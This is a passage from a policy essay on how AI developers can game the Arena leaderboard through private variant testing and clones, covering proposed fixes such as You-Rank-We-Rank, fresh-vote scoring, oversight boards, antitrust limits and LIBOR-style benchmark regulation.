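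The auditors want Arena to make sampling fairer by using its founders' own rule, which favours pairs of models whose results are still uncertain. Google and OpenAI would then lose much of the extra data they get from having their models shown so often. But visitors would see the best models less often, and Arena says its users value frequent access to them. The rule could also encourage private testing, because a new variant has no votes and would get priority. A developer that kept entering new variants would keep receiving extra battles, so Arena would also need to limit variants.

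The easiest proposal to carry out is a complete public list of retired models. It would let outsiders check whether Arena treats open and proprietary models alike, but it wouldn't change what a developer gains by gaming. Singh and colleagues also asked for regular reports, perhaps every quarter, on which models Arena had tested and how often it had shown each one.

### How Arena's rules changed

LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, published the first rules for unreleased models on 1 March 2024. They let developers test models under code names and withdraw them, but didn't limit the number of variants or require developers to release the version they had tested.

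Arena's rules restricted the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could download or use. Arena should therefore have kept Meta's experimental Maverick off the leaderboard in April 2025 unless Meta offered that version to the public somewhere. Arena's later complaint about Meta, which Willison quotes, suggests that its staff hadn't realised how much the experimental version differed from the one Meta released.

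In its 2024 rules, the site also promised to release data on models that had never reached the leaderboard, with their names replaced by "anonymous". Outsiders could have used this data to study private tests, but Singh and colleagues found that the published data left out those models' battles. When the site, by then called LMArena, rewrote its policy in mid-2025, it said only that it "may" release such data, and the current policy doesn't mention releasing it.

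In its reply to the audit, Arena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. With 2,000 votes each, the best of ten identical variants scores about 12 points too high, so a developer that stopped at ten could get three-quarters of the gain from 27 variants without a warning label.

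Arena introduced a broader label on 18 September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The label marks a score as "preliminary" if the developer tested the model anonymously before release, even if it tested only one variant. But Arena removes the label after "enough fresh votes", and no longer says how many that is. The label also doesn't show whether the developer tested one variant or 27.

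By April 2026 Arena had added rules for developers that want a public score before the official release. These apply when a developer offers a new model to the public on Arena first:

- The developer must announce publicly that the model will be available elsewhere within two weeks of the score.
- It must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.
- It must give Arena access to the model for at least 30 days.

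If the developer breaks any of these conditions, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The policy sets no further penalty. Under these rules, Meta would have had to confirm in writing that the experimental Maverick was the model it was about to release. If that confirmation had been false, Arena would have removed the score once somebody noticed. But the launch headlines would already have appeared, and Meta could have returned to the leaderboard with the real version.

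The requirement for written confirmation also covers only these early releases. If a developer tests a model under a code name and then releases it in the ordinary way, the policy calls for a preliminary label but doesn't require the developer to confirm that the tested and released versions match.

The current policy is slightly stricter about which models qualify. Arena now accepts only "first-party foundation models" that are available worldwide, which rules out another company's repackaged version of a model. In April, the policy still let developers choose a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) for public models. A developer could have used one to make a model more appealing to voters than the version its customers used. The current policy no longer mentions this option but doesn't forbid it.

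| Proposal | Arena's current rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score | Only the developer sees the score unless it releases the model | Refused |
| Limit private variants | Developers may test several variants, as capacity allows | Refused |
| Retire equal shares of each type of model | Arena may retire any model and gives some possible reasons | Not adopted |
| Favour pairs with uncertain results | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments | Altered |
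| List retired models | Arena keeps a public list | Adopted |

Arena has therefore acted most on the changes that hurt developers least. The auditors had complained that the conditions for retiring a model were too vague to check. The new wording is even vaguer, because it drops the old minimum of 3,000 votes and presents the remaining reasons only as examples.

Arena argues that it can show some models more often without distorting their scores, because its calculation gives less weight to battles between models that meet often. It improved this correction in July 2025. The correction deals with bias in the scores, but Arena acknowledged at the time that it also widens the margins of error. It doesn't affect who receives the data, which was the auditors' other complaint.

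Arena's *FAQ* defends private testing by saying that AI companies try many variations privately anyway, and that Arena lets the public take part. That is a good reason to allow the tests, but it doesn't explain why only the developer should see the results.

### Why copies pay even in public

Even if Arena published every score, a developer could still gain by entering the same model several times. Hays and colleagues call these copies clones. They study a leaderboard with no private testing, where voters are honest and the Bradley-Terry formula describes their choices correctly. Clones help the developer even under these ideal conditions because the number of votes is limited.

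Each clone of a model gets its own votes and therefore another chance to be lucky, which Hays and colleagues call the "lottery ticket" effect. Suppose ten developers each enter one equally good model, so each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer instead enters ten copies of its model, it has ten of the 19 models competing, and its chance rises to about 53%.

A clone also changes the win rates of all the other models, because they have to face it in battles. Their win rates fall if the clone is strong and rise if it is weak. This "new competitor" effect can help or hurt the developer, but it is small when there are many models and many votes.

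Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, submitting another copy of a model benefits its developer whenever the model has a real but uncertain chance of winning a leaderboard that matters to the developer. Suppose some leaderboards account for half of everything the developer could win. On each one, its model has at least a 20% chance of coming first, and so do its rivals combined. Another copy then raises the developer's expected winnings by at least 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2% of the total prize, minus a small allowance for the new competitor effect.

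Arena can't easily ban clones, because it can't inspect proprietary models and a developer could get around a ban by making tiny changes to each copy. There are also honest reasons for entering very similar models. In July 2026, for example, Arena added Claude Opus 5 to its text leaderboard at both the "high" and "max" effort settings. Its image leaderboards have listed ByteDance's Seedream 4 separately for different hosting services. These entries can perform differently, so they aren't exact clones, but each one gives the developer another chance of a high score.

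### You-Rank-We-Rank

Hays and colleagues' solution, You-Rank-We-Rank, doesn't require Arena to identify clones. Each developer submits a ranking of its own models, and Arena calculates scores from the votes as usual. It then lowers any score that conflicts with the developer's ranking:

final score of a model = the lowest score among that model and all the models its developer ranked above it

Suppose a developer enters two identical copies of a large model and one smaller model. The developer ranks them in that order, but can't know which copy will score higher by chance. The table shows two possible results.

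| Developer's order | Votes, first case | Final score | Votes, second case | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 1,510 | 1,510 | 1,495 | 1,495 |
| Copy 2 | 1,495 | 1,495 | 1,510 | 1,495 |
| Smaller model | 1,480 | 1,480 | 1,500 | 1,495 |

In the first case, the votes match the developer's ranking, so the scores don't change. In the second, the votes put both of the other models above Copy 1, so all three get the lowest score, 1,495. Under Arena's present method, the developer's best score would be 1,510 in both cases. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, it is 1,510 in the first case and 1,495 in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, the average is 1,502.5, the same as the developer would have got by entering Copy 1 alone.

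Organisers of the machine-learning conference ICML have tried a related method in which authors rank their own papers. When reviewers' scores conflict with an author's ranking, the method in effect averages the scores. Averaging would still reward clones on Arena. With a standard error of ten points, a developer who submitted two copies would gain about three points on average, compared with six under the present method and none if Arena took the lowest score.

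You-Rank-We-Rank doesn't remove the new competitor effect, so Hays and colleagues can promise only that clones gain very little. They limit a developer's gain over entering each model once to order 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair of models. Four times as many votes would halve that limit. The detailed proof adds another term that shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so the guarantee needs both many votes and many models. It doesn't give a maximum gain in points or places for a site of Arena's size.

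The method also helps accuracy if developers rank their models correctly. Hays and colleagues prove that, in that case, the method can't increase the largest error in any model's score. But the correction only lowers scores, which disadvantages a developer with several good models. If two different models are equally strong and the standard error is ten points, the one the developer ranks second will score about six points too low on average.

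### What the simulations found

To estimate the effect on real leaderboards, Hays and colleagues took Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 and treated them as the models' true strengths. They generated artificial votes for six leaderboards, added one to five clones of each model in turn, and recorded how far that model's best copy rose.

Under the current method, some models gained seven or more places from a single clone. Each additional clone added a smaller gain. The gains were largest on the coding, expert and multi-turn leaderboards, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, and much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes per pair.

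The best models gained little, partly because a model in third place can rise only two places. Most of the large gains went to models in crowded parts of the ranking. Clones therefore threaten the contest for first place less than the figure of seven places suggests, although rising from third to first may be worth more to a developer than rising from 60th to 53rd.

Under You-Rank-We-Rank, the average gain was close to zero, however many clones the developer entered, though a few models still rose by up to about two places. The final rankings were also more accurate, often with dozens fewer pairs of models in the wrong order.

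Developers won't always know which of their models voters prefer, so Hays and colleagues repeated the test with mistakes in the developers' rankings. The method was still more accurate than the present one at most levels of error, and lost its advantage only when the number of wrongly ordered pairs was about as large as the number of models, around 300. These results depend on artificial votes that follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which real votes don't.

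### When developers misreport or wait

A developer may have a reason to rank its models dishonestly. Suppose its proprietary model is slightly better than its open-weight one but has no chance of coming first overall, while the open-weight model could win among open models. If the developer ranks them truthfully, an unlucky score for the proprietary model will drag down the open-weight model too. The developer can avoid this by ranking the open-weight model first.

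Hays and colleagues suggest applying the correction separately within each leaderboard, so that the proprietary model couldn't affect the open-weight ranking. A developer that entered each model once would then have no reason to lie. But two models could rank in one order on the overall leaderboard and the opposite order on another, which would confuse readers.

They also propose correcting scores only when the models' margins of error overlap. If a developer ranked a model scoring 1,400 above one scoring 1,500, and their margins did not overlap, the better model would keep its 1,500. Clones usually have overlapping margins, so the correction would still apply to them. This version is probably the most practical for Arena, because a developer's ranking mistake would matter less as more votes came in.

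Releasing models over time creates a harder problem. A company could enter one clone, see its score, then enter another and rank it first. The new clone would have no model above it to lower its score, so the company could repeat this until one did well. Arena couldn't simply require developers to rank new models last, because a new model is often the developer's best.

Frequent releases are already common. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Arena added five dated versions of Amazon's experimental Nova chat model to its text leaderboard. They may all have been real improvements, but nobody could tell from the names.

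Arena's changelog, which records changes to its scoring method, shows no sign that Arena has adopted You-Rank-We-Rank. Adopting it also wouldn't stop dishonest voting, which Arena tries to limit by filtering out votes from users with abnormal voting patterns.

### Starting again with fresh votes

You-Rank-We-Rank doesn't address private testing. A developer could test 27 variants under code names and enter only the one with the highest score. The developer would then have no other variant to rank, so the correction would never apply.

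Hays and colleagues suggest leaving the votes from private tests out of the public score. Developers could still test in private, and the results would help them rank their own models correctly, but luck in a private test would no longer carry over to the public score. If a developer tested 27 identical variants and released one, that variant's expected public score would be the same as that of an equally good model that had never been tested privately.

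With its preliminary label, Arena only warns readers that the old votes are still in the score. Arena can exclude them. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four specialised leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, though its changelog doesn't explain why.

The main drawback would be a delay in scores. Arena listed GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released it, which would have been very difficult without votes from before the launch. Claude Opus 4.5 appeared two days after its release that November. If Arena collected those votes after the release, a score might take only a few days for a popular model and would probably take longer for a less popular one.

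A lucky score would also be worth less if Arena let models share a rank again, as it did until November 2025. If Arena had given each model its best possible rank in late November 2026, three Google models and Meta's Muse Wonder would have shared first place. But models with few votes have wide margins of error and would tie with stronger models more easily, so developers might prefer to announce a rank before many people have voted.

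More votes make luck less important under any of these rules. Since March 2026 Arena has turned 10% of its one-model chats into battles, and in May it began counting the votes from them. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the developer whose model they had been talking to, so Arena had to correct for both of these new biases.

Fresh votes would make it easier for a developer to hold back, but its rivals could still gain by testing variants to find one that voters really prefer. A rule that removed this advantage too would have to limit how much developers can learn from Arena's visitors, which is part of what Arena sells.

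## Who could make the rules bind

Arena can drop any rule it writes for itself, as it did with its promise to release all the votes behind the leaderboard. Before a developer gives up gaming the leaderboard, it needs to know that the rule against gaming will still apply at its rivals' next launch, and that somebody will notice if they break it.

The invented payoffs used earlier give an idea of how strong enforcement has to be. Gaming earned a developer 1 + 2s more than restraint, where s is the share of rivals that game, so restraint pays when

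chance of detection × penalty > 1 + 2s

If every rival games the leaderboard and detection is certain, any penalty above 3 is enough to deter a developer from doing the same. If only one breach in four is detected, the penalty must be above 12. Making tests easier to see can therefore work as well as raising the penalty.

Arena, the developers, their audiences and governments could each change this calculation. Who would enforce the rules and what could go wrong depend on which of them acts.

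### Arena policing itself

Arena could act fastest, because it holds the records and needs nobody's permission. It already publishes its ranking code and a log of changes to its method, but the policy it updated in April 2026 contains no mention of an oversight board or outside auditor.

The simplest addition would be a public log of private tests, showing the number of variants and votes behind each released model. Developers would have more reason to test fewer variants, because readers could see whether a score came from a single attempt or was the best of 27. But Arena would be reporting on its own customers, and outsiders would have to trust that the log was complete.

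An oversight board could check the log. It would also have to approve changes to the scoring rules, since Arena's staff may know which customers a change would help. Its members would need the right to publish their objections, and fixed terms so that Arena couldn't replace anyone who caused trouble. Choosing members would be difficult, because a board full of large developers might protect the extra battles and data that their models receive, while one without any developers might not know which tricks to look for.

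With access to Arena's records, an outside auditor could directly check what Singh and colleagues had to investigate from a distance. It could count the variants, recalculate the scores by computer, and compare how Arena treats developers that pay with how it treats those that don't. It would probably have to sample the discarded votes rather than check them all, because Arena had collected more than 82 million votes by June 2026.

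Arena would presumably pay the auditor, which would bring back the conflict of interest in a milder form. The same problem affects the Academic Partnerships Program, through which Arena has funded independent research on evaluation since February 2026. The research may well be good, but academics are badly placed to audit Arena if they depend on it for money.

Arena could be open about its procedures without revealing everything. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a theoretical model of how tests lose their value, distinguishes secrecy about test questions from secrecy about how an evaluator works. In the model, keeping questions private protects a test, but a private test without open procedures or independence from the companies it measures is vulnerable to capture. Arena's questions come from visitors, so it has less to hide than most evaluators. It could keep code names secret until a launch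 and still publish how many variants each developer had tested.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have recently given outsiders much more access than Arena gives anyone. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

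On Arena, the developer decides whether a private result becomes public. The embedded evaluators, however, can publish their findings even if the company dislikes them. METR used this right in November, when it said Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

Their access also has limits that an auditor inside Arena would probably face. METR (November 2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Developers could make the same objection to publishing the scores of their rejected variants, but would find it harder to argue that the number of variants was a trade secret.

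### Developers acting together

Developers could also sign a code among themselves that requires each to disclose its private tests, or agree to leave Arena together once enough of them had signed. That condition would keep any developer from leaving alone. In the earlier example, a developer with ten rivals ended up better off than before only if at least nine of them left too, so the agreement should take effect only once at least ten of the eleven developers had signed.

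AI developers might break American competition law if they agreed to leave the leaderboard together. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that law, explains that a company may refuse to do business with another on its own, but an agreement among competitors to do so may be an illegal boycott, especially if they have market power together. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would have trouble arguing that they lack that power.

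In an uncomfortably similar FTC case, a group of California car dealers boycotted a newspaper to stop it from telling readers how to use wholesale prices when shopping for a car. The FTC proved that the boycott affected price competition and had no reasonable justification. Arena also helps shoppers compare products. Developers could reply that its comparisons are misleading, but they would have to prove this and explain why they couldn't have complained or left separately.

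Good intentions may not help much either. In another FTC case, lawyers in Washington, D.C. stopped representing poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers argued that higher fees would improve their clients' defence, but in 1990 the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's ruling against the lawyers.

A joint promise to stop advertising Arena scores would carry a similar risk, since the FTC warns that agreements between competitors to restrict truthful advertising may be illegal. A developer acting alone can stop citing its rank. It can also leave publicly and hope others follow, as Yale Law School did, provided each decides independently.

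A code that required disclosure would be easier to defend, because buyers would get more information. A shared limit on private testing is harder to judge, since testing is one of the ways developers compete. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked competition law experts about agreements to slow AI development for safety. Most opposed a special exemption, but many wanted clearer guidance from the authorities. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it is likely to challenge a plan. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could work within existing law.

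One of the experts cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by its members, arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The court rejected that argument. Developers would therefore do better to defend a code as a way to make competition on Arena more accurate than as a way to escape a harmful contest.

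Competitors that want to cooperate have little official guidance to rely on. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on such cooperation in December 2024, saying the guidelines were no longer reliable. In February 2026 the two agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover, including data sharing.

A recent lawsuit might also make developers' lawyers hesitate over any joint announcement about Arena. On 18 September 2026, four paying users filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. The case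 isn't about leaderboards, and the allegation doesn't show that there was an agreement.

The Trump administration has shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies coordinate a slowdown. The companies asked Congress and regulators for one, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, whose title gives the administration's view that they were trying to protect themselves from competitors. Miller, a competition lawyer, is more optimistic. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he argues that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

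Asking the government for common rules is safer than agreeing on them privately. Even the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit don't object to such requests, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

A lawful code would still need someone to enforce it. The members could expel a developer that cheated, but expulsion would do it little harm if it kept its place on Arena. Developers that never signed could also keep testing dozens of variants. If Google and OpenAI held back while Meta and Alibaba didn't, the code would mainly raise Meta's and Alibaba's rankings and lower Google's and OpenAI's.

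### What readers could demand

Readers can make a lucky score less valuable by asking how many variants the developer tested. A reporter could ask before announcing a new leader, and a large customer could ask before signing a contract. If enough people distrusted a missing answer as they do a missing score, a developer that had tested only one variant would gain by disclosing it, and one that had tested three would want to show that it hadn't tested 27. Developers would then have a reason to test fewer variants, as long as Arena confirmed their answers.

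Reading several rankings also helps. Suppose luck adds 13 points to a model's score on one leaderboard but doesn't affect its scores on two others that use the same scale. A reader who averages the three scores gets a result only about four points too high.

More rankings make the problem worse if developers choose which one to quote. Suppose ten equally good models appear on five independent leaderboards. Each model has a 10% chance of coming first on any one of them, but a 41% chance of coming first on at least one. About four in ten developers could advertise a first place that came from chance. Readers should decide which rankings to trust before seeing who won.

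Other rankings are also vulnerable to gaming and conflicts of interest. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) reports that companies spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on tests such as ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this, and the arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

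Nobody can make readers more careful, and even careful readers have reasons to simplify. IT之家 counts gaps within the margin of error as ties, yet it announced in a headline on 23 November 2026 that Gemini 4 Neon had entered in third place, two points ahead of the model in fourth. A reporter who waits for a testing history may lose the story to one who doesn't, so reporters also face a small collective action problem.

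Large buyers are in a better position, because they don't need to decide on launch day. A government department or a bank could refuse to consider any Arena score that comes without a testing history. But that would matter most to developers that sell to businesses, and those developers already depend less on Arena than makers of consumer chatbots do.

### What regulators did after LIBOR

Financial regulators have dealt with a similar problem. LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an average of the interest rates at which large banks said they could borrow from one another. It determined payments on loans and other contracts around the world. The banks held many of these contracts, so they could profit by reporting a rate that was slightly too high or too low. Between June 2012 and February 2013, American and British regulators fined three banks a total of more than $2.6 billion,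 according to IOSCO's *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013).

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's financial market regulators, wrote 19 principles for organisations that publish financial benchmarks. One danger it identified was that companies could choose whether to submit data and which data to submit. AI developers have much the same choice when they test in private.

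IOSCO wanted administrators to disclose conflicts of interest and ensure that no employee's pay depended on the benchmark's level. It said they should also have an oversight body, consult users before important changes, keep records for five years and arrange audits. If an administrator's other business creates a conflict, the oversight body should be independent and include a balanced range of interested parties.

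The principles are voluntary. Administrators publish a statement each year on how far they comply and explain any exceptions, and small benchmarks can adopt simpler arrangements. In 2015 IOSCO found a "significant market reaction" to the principles, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO reports on review of implementation of principles for financial benchmarks* (2015). That suggests administrators took the principles seriously, but it doesn't show that manipulation became less common. Administrators had good reason to cooperate, because regulators had just imposed billions in fines and were considering new laws.

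The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/1011* made many of these duties compulsory. It lets regulators order an administrator to give up a business that creates a serious conflict of interest, or to stop publishing the benchmark. The most important benchmarks also need an independent audit every year, and any user can ask the administrator to publish the details.

| Duty in the EU regulation | Equivalent on Arena | Would it transfer? |
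|---|---|---|
| Separate the benchmark from conflicting business | Staff who set scoring rules don't sell evaluations | Yes, with difficulty |
| Disclose conflicts of interest | Arena names the ranked developers that pay it | Yes |
| Have an oversight body | A board reviews the rules and the test log | Yes |
| Record discarded data and the reasons | Arena keeps the votes it rejects | Yes, with protection for users' privacy |
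| Get a yearly outside audit | An auditor recalculates the ranking | Yes |
| Have contributors provide all relevant data | Developers disclose every variant they test | Yes |
| Use real transactions where possible | None, because votes aren't trades | No |
| Require contributors to stay if necessary | Developers can't leave | It could, but would do harm |

The duty to provide all relevant data would most change what a developer gains by restraint, because a developer could no longer hide its rejected variants. Separating Arena's public ranking from the analysis it sells would be hardest. Both use the same votes, so Arena could separate its staff but not its data.

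A rate like LIBOR becomes unreliable if too many banks stop contributing, so EU rules let regulators make a bank keep contributing to a critical benchmark, at first for up to four weeks and eventually for as long as five years. A similar rule would keep Arena's ranking complete, but developers would lose the threat of leaving, which gives their complaints some weight.

Enforcement by a public authority would be much harder to escape than a voluntary code, but it could also be slow and expensive. The EU adopted its regulation on financial benchmarks four years after the first large LIBOR fines. The regulation originally applied detailed requirements to every administrator, however unimportant its benchmarks, as the EU acknowledged when it amended the law in 2025. Most of the duties now apply only to the more important benchmarks and to certain climate benchmarks. Rules written for AI leaderboards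 could have the same fault. Arena could afford a compliance department, but a university group might close its small leaderboard instead.

### Laws that already apply

The EU regulation probably doesn't cover Arena. A score calculated from votes might meet its broad definition of an index, but an index becomes a benchmark only when people use it to value a financial instrument, set payments under certain financial contracts or measure an investment fund. Polymarket's bets on Arena's ranking come closest to such a use. Even if they counted as financial instruments, Arena would still face the €50 billion main threshold for an important benchmark. Regulators can treat a smaller benchmark as important, but only if it has few substitutes and its failure would do serious harm, for example to markets or consumers.

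Several important parts of the EU's AI Act rely on benchmarks, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the problems with AI testing. For instance, test results can help regulators decide whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The act's duties fall mainly on companies that develop, sell or use AI, so it applies more clearly to the models on Arena than to the ranking itself. The review argues that benchmarks should have to meet the same standards of transparency and fairness as the models they measure.

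Consumer law is more directly useful. In the United States, the FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which include misleading advertising. It might have examined Meta's launch of Maverick, for example, because the company advertised the score of a version that people couldn't download. But Meta had called that version experimental, and Maverick was free to download, so it would have been harder to show that the claim had cost consumers anything.

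In November 2026 a California judge let customers proceed with part of a lawsuit over how Anthropic advertised the usage limits of its paid Claude plans, finding the advertising "plausibly misleading", according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. The judge hasn't decided whether Anthropic misled anyone. The case concerns how much customers could use a product they had paid for, which is easier to prove than the effect of an inflated leaderboard rank.

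Selective disclosure would be a harder case than Maverick. A developer that tests 27 variants and advertises first place is telling the truth about its rank. A customer would have to argue that leaving out the other 26 results was misleading and that the difference mattered. Since luck adds perhaps 13 to 20 points, or two or three extra wins in 100 battles, a judge might find the difference too small to matter.

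Consumer law could also make some of Arena's promises harder to break. Arena tells the public that it ranks released models whether or not their developers pay. If it secretly removed a model for a customer, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive. But the law wouldn't require Arena to adopt a better policy, and Arena could still change its current one openly.

### Public money for other rankings

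Governments could also pay for evaluation. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that regulators should provide places where different groups can discuss and challenge how AI is evaluated. It also calls for repeated evaluations of AI in particular uses and places, which is almost the opposite of a single worldwide ranking.

LatamBoard, a project for Latin America, is trying to build something similar. In *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026), its founders invite universities, public institutions, professional groups and companies to contribute their own tests. For example, a health ministry could publish the test it uses to choose a medical chatbot, and hospitals could consult the results. The founders admit this will be difficult in sensitive fields like healthcare, because the region's professional institutions haven't yet organised themselves to give such tests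 authority.

A public evaluator would have no reason to please paying developers, but its ranking would change their behaviour only if their customers read it. That seems achievable for hospitals and government departments, which can require suppliers to take a test. It is much less likely for people choosing a chatbot at home. The evaluator could also lose its funding after an election or come under pressure to favour a national company.

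Governments might get more for their money by paying an auditor to examine Arena. The auditor wouldn't need to attract visitors, and Arena couldn't threaten its income. It would still need Arena's permission to see the records, or a law requiring Arena to open them.

### The case for leaving it to competition

Some people would leave this to the market. Arena is hard to avoid mainly for developers that need the general public's attention, and newcomers like Design Arena can still find an audience. If people came to distrust Arena, a competitor could publish every test and advertise itself as the honest ranking. Arena's $3.1 billion valuation gives it a strong reason to prevent that.

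Regulation could also protect Arena from competitors. IOSCO asked for lighter treatment of new benchmarks because strict rules can keep newcomers out. An official licence could persuade more readers that Arena's ranking was the only one that mattered. A law written around votes on chat answers might also be out of date before it took effect, since Arena is already starting to rank agents.

Competition may not reward the more accurate leaderboard, however. Developers, rather than readers, pay for the rankings, and they may prefer an evaluator that lets them keep bad results private. Most readers can't tell which ranking is more accurate. A stricter leaderboard could therefore win researchers' respect and still have trouble getting early access to new models. Good alternatives are also hard to make. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that developers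 have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for creating meaningful tests of the most advanced models.

Competition would work better if readers could see how each leaderboard treats the developers that pay it. A government could require any large leaderboard to name those developers and disclose how many model variants were tested to get each score. It could still let leaderboards choose their own scoring methods and let readers decide which leaderboard to use.
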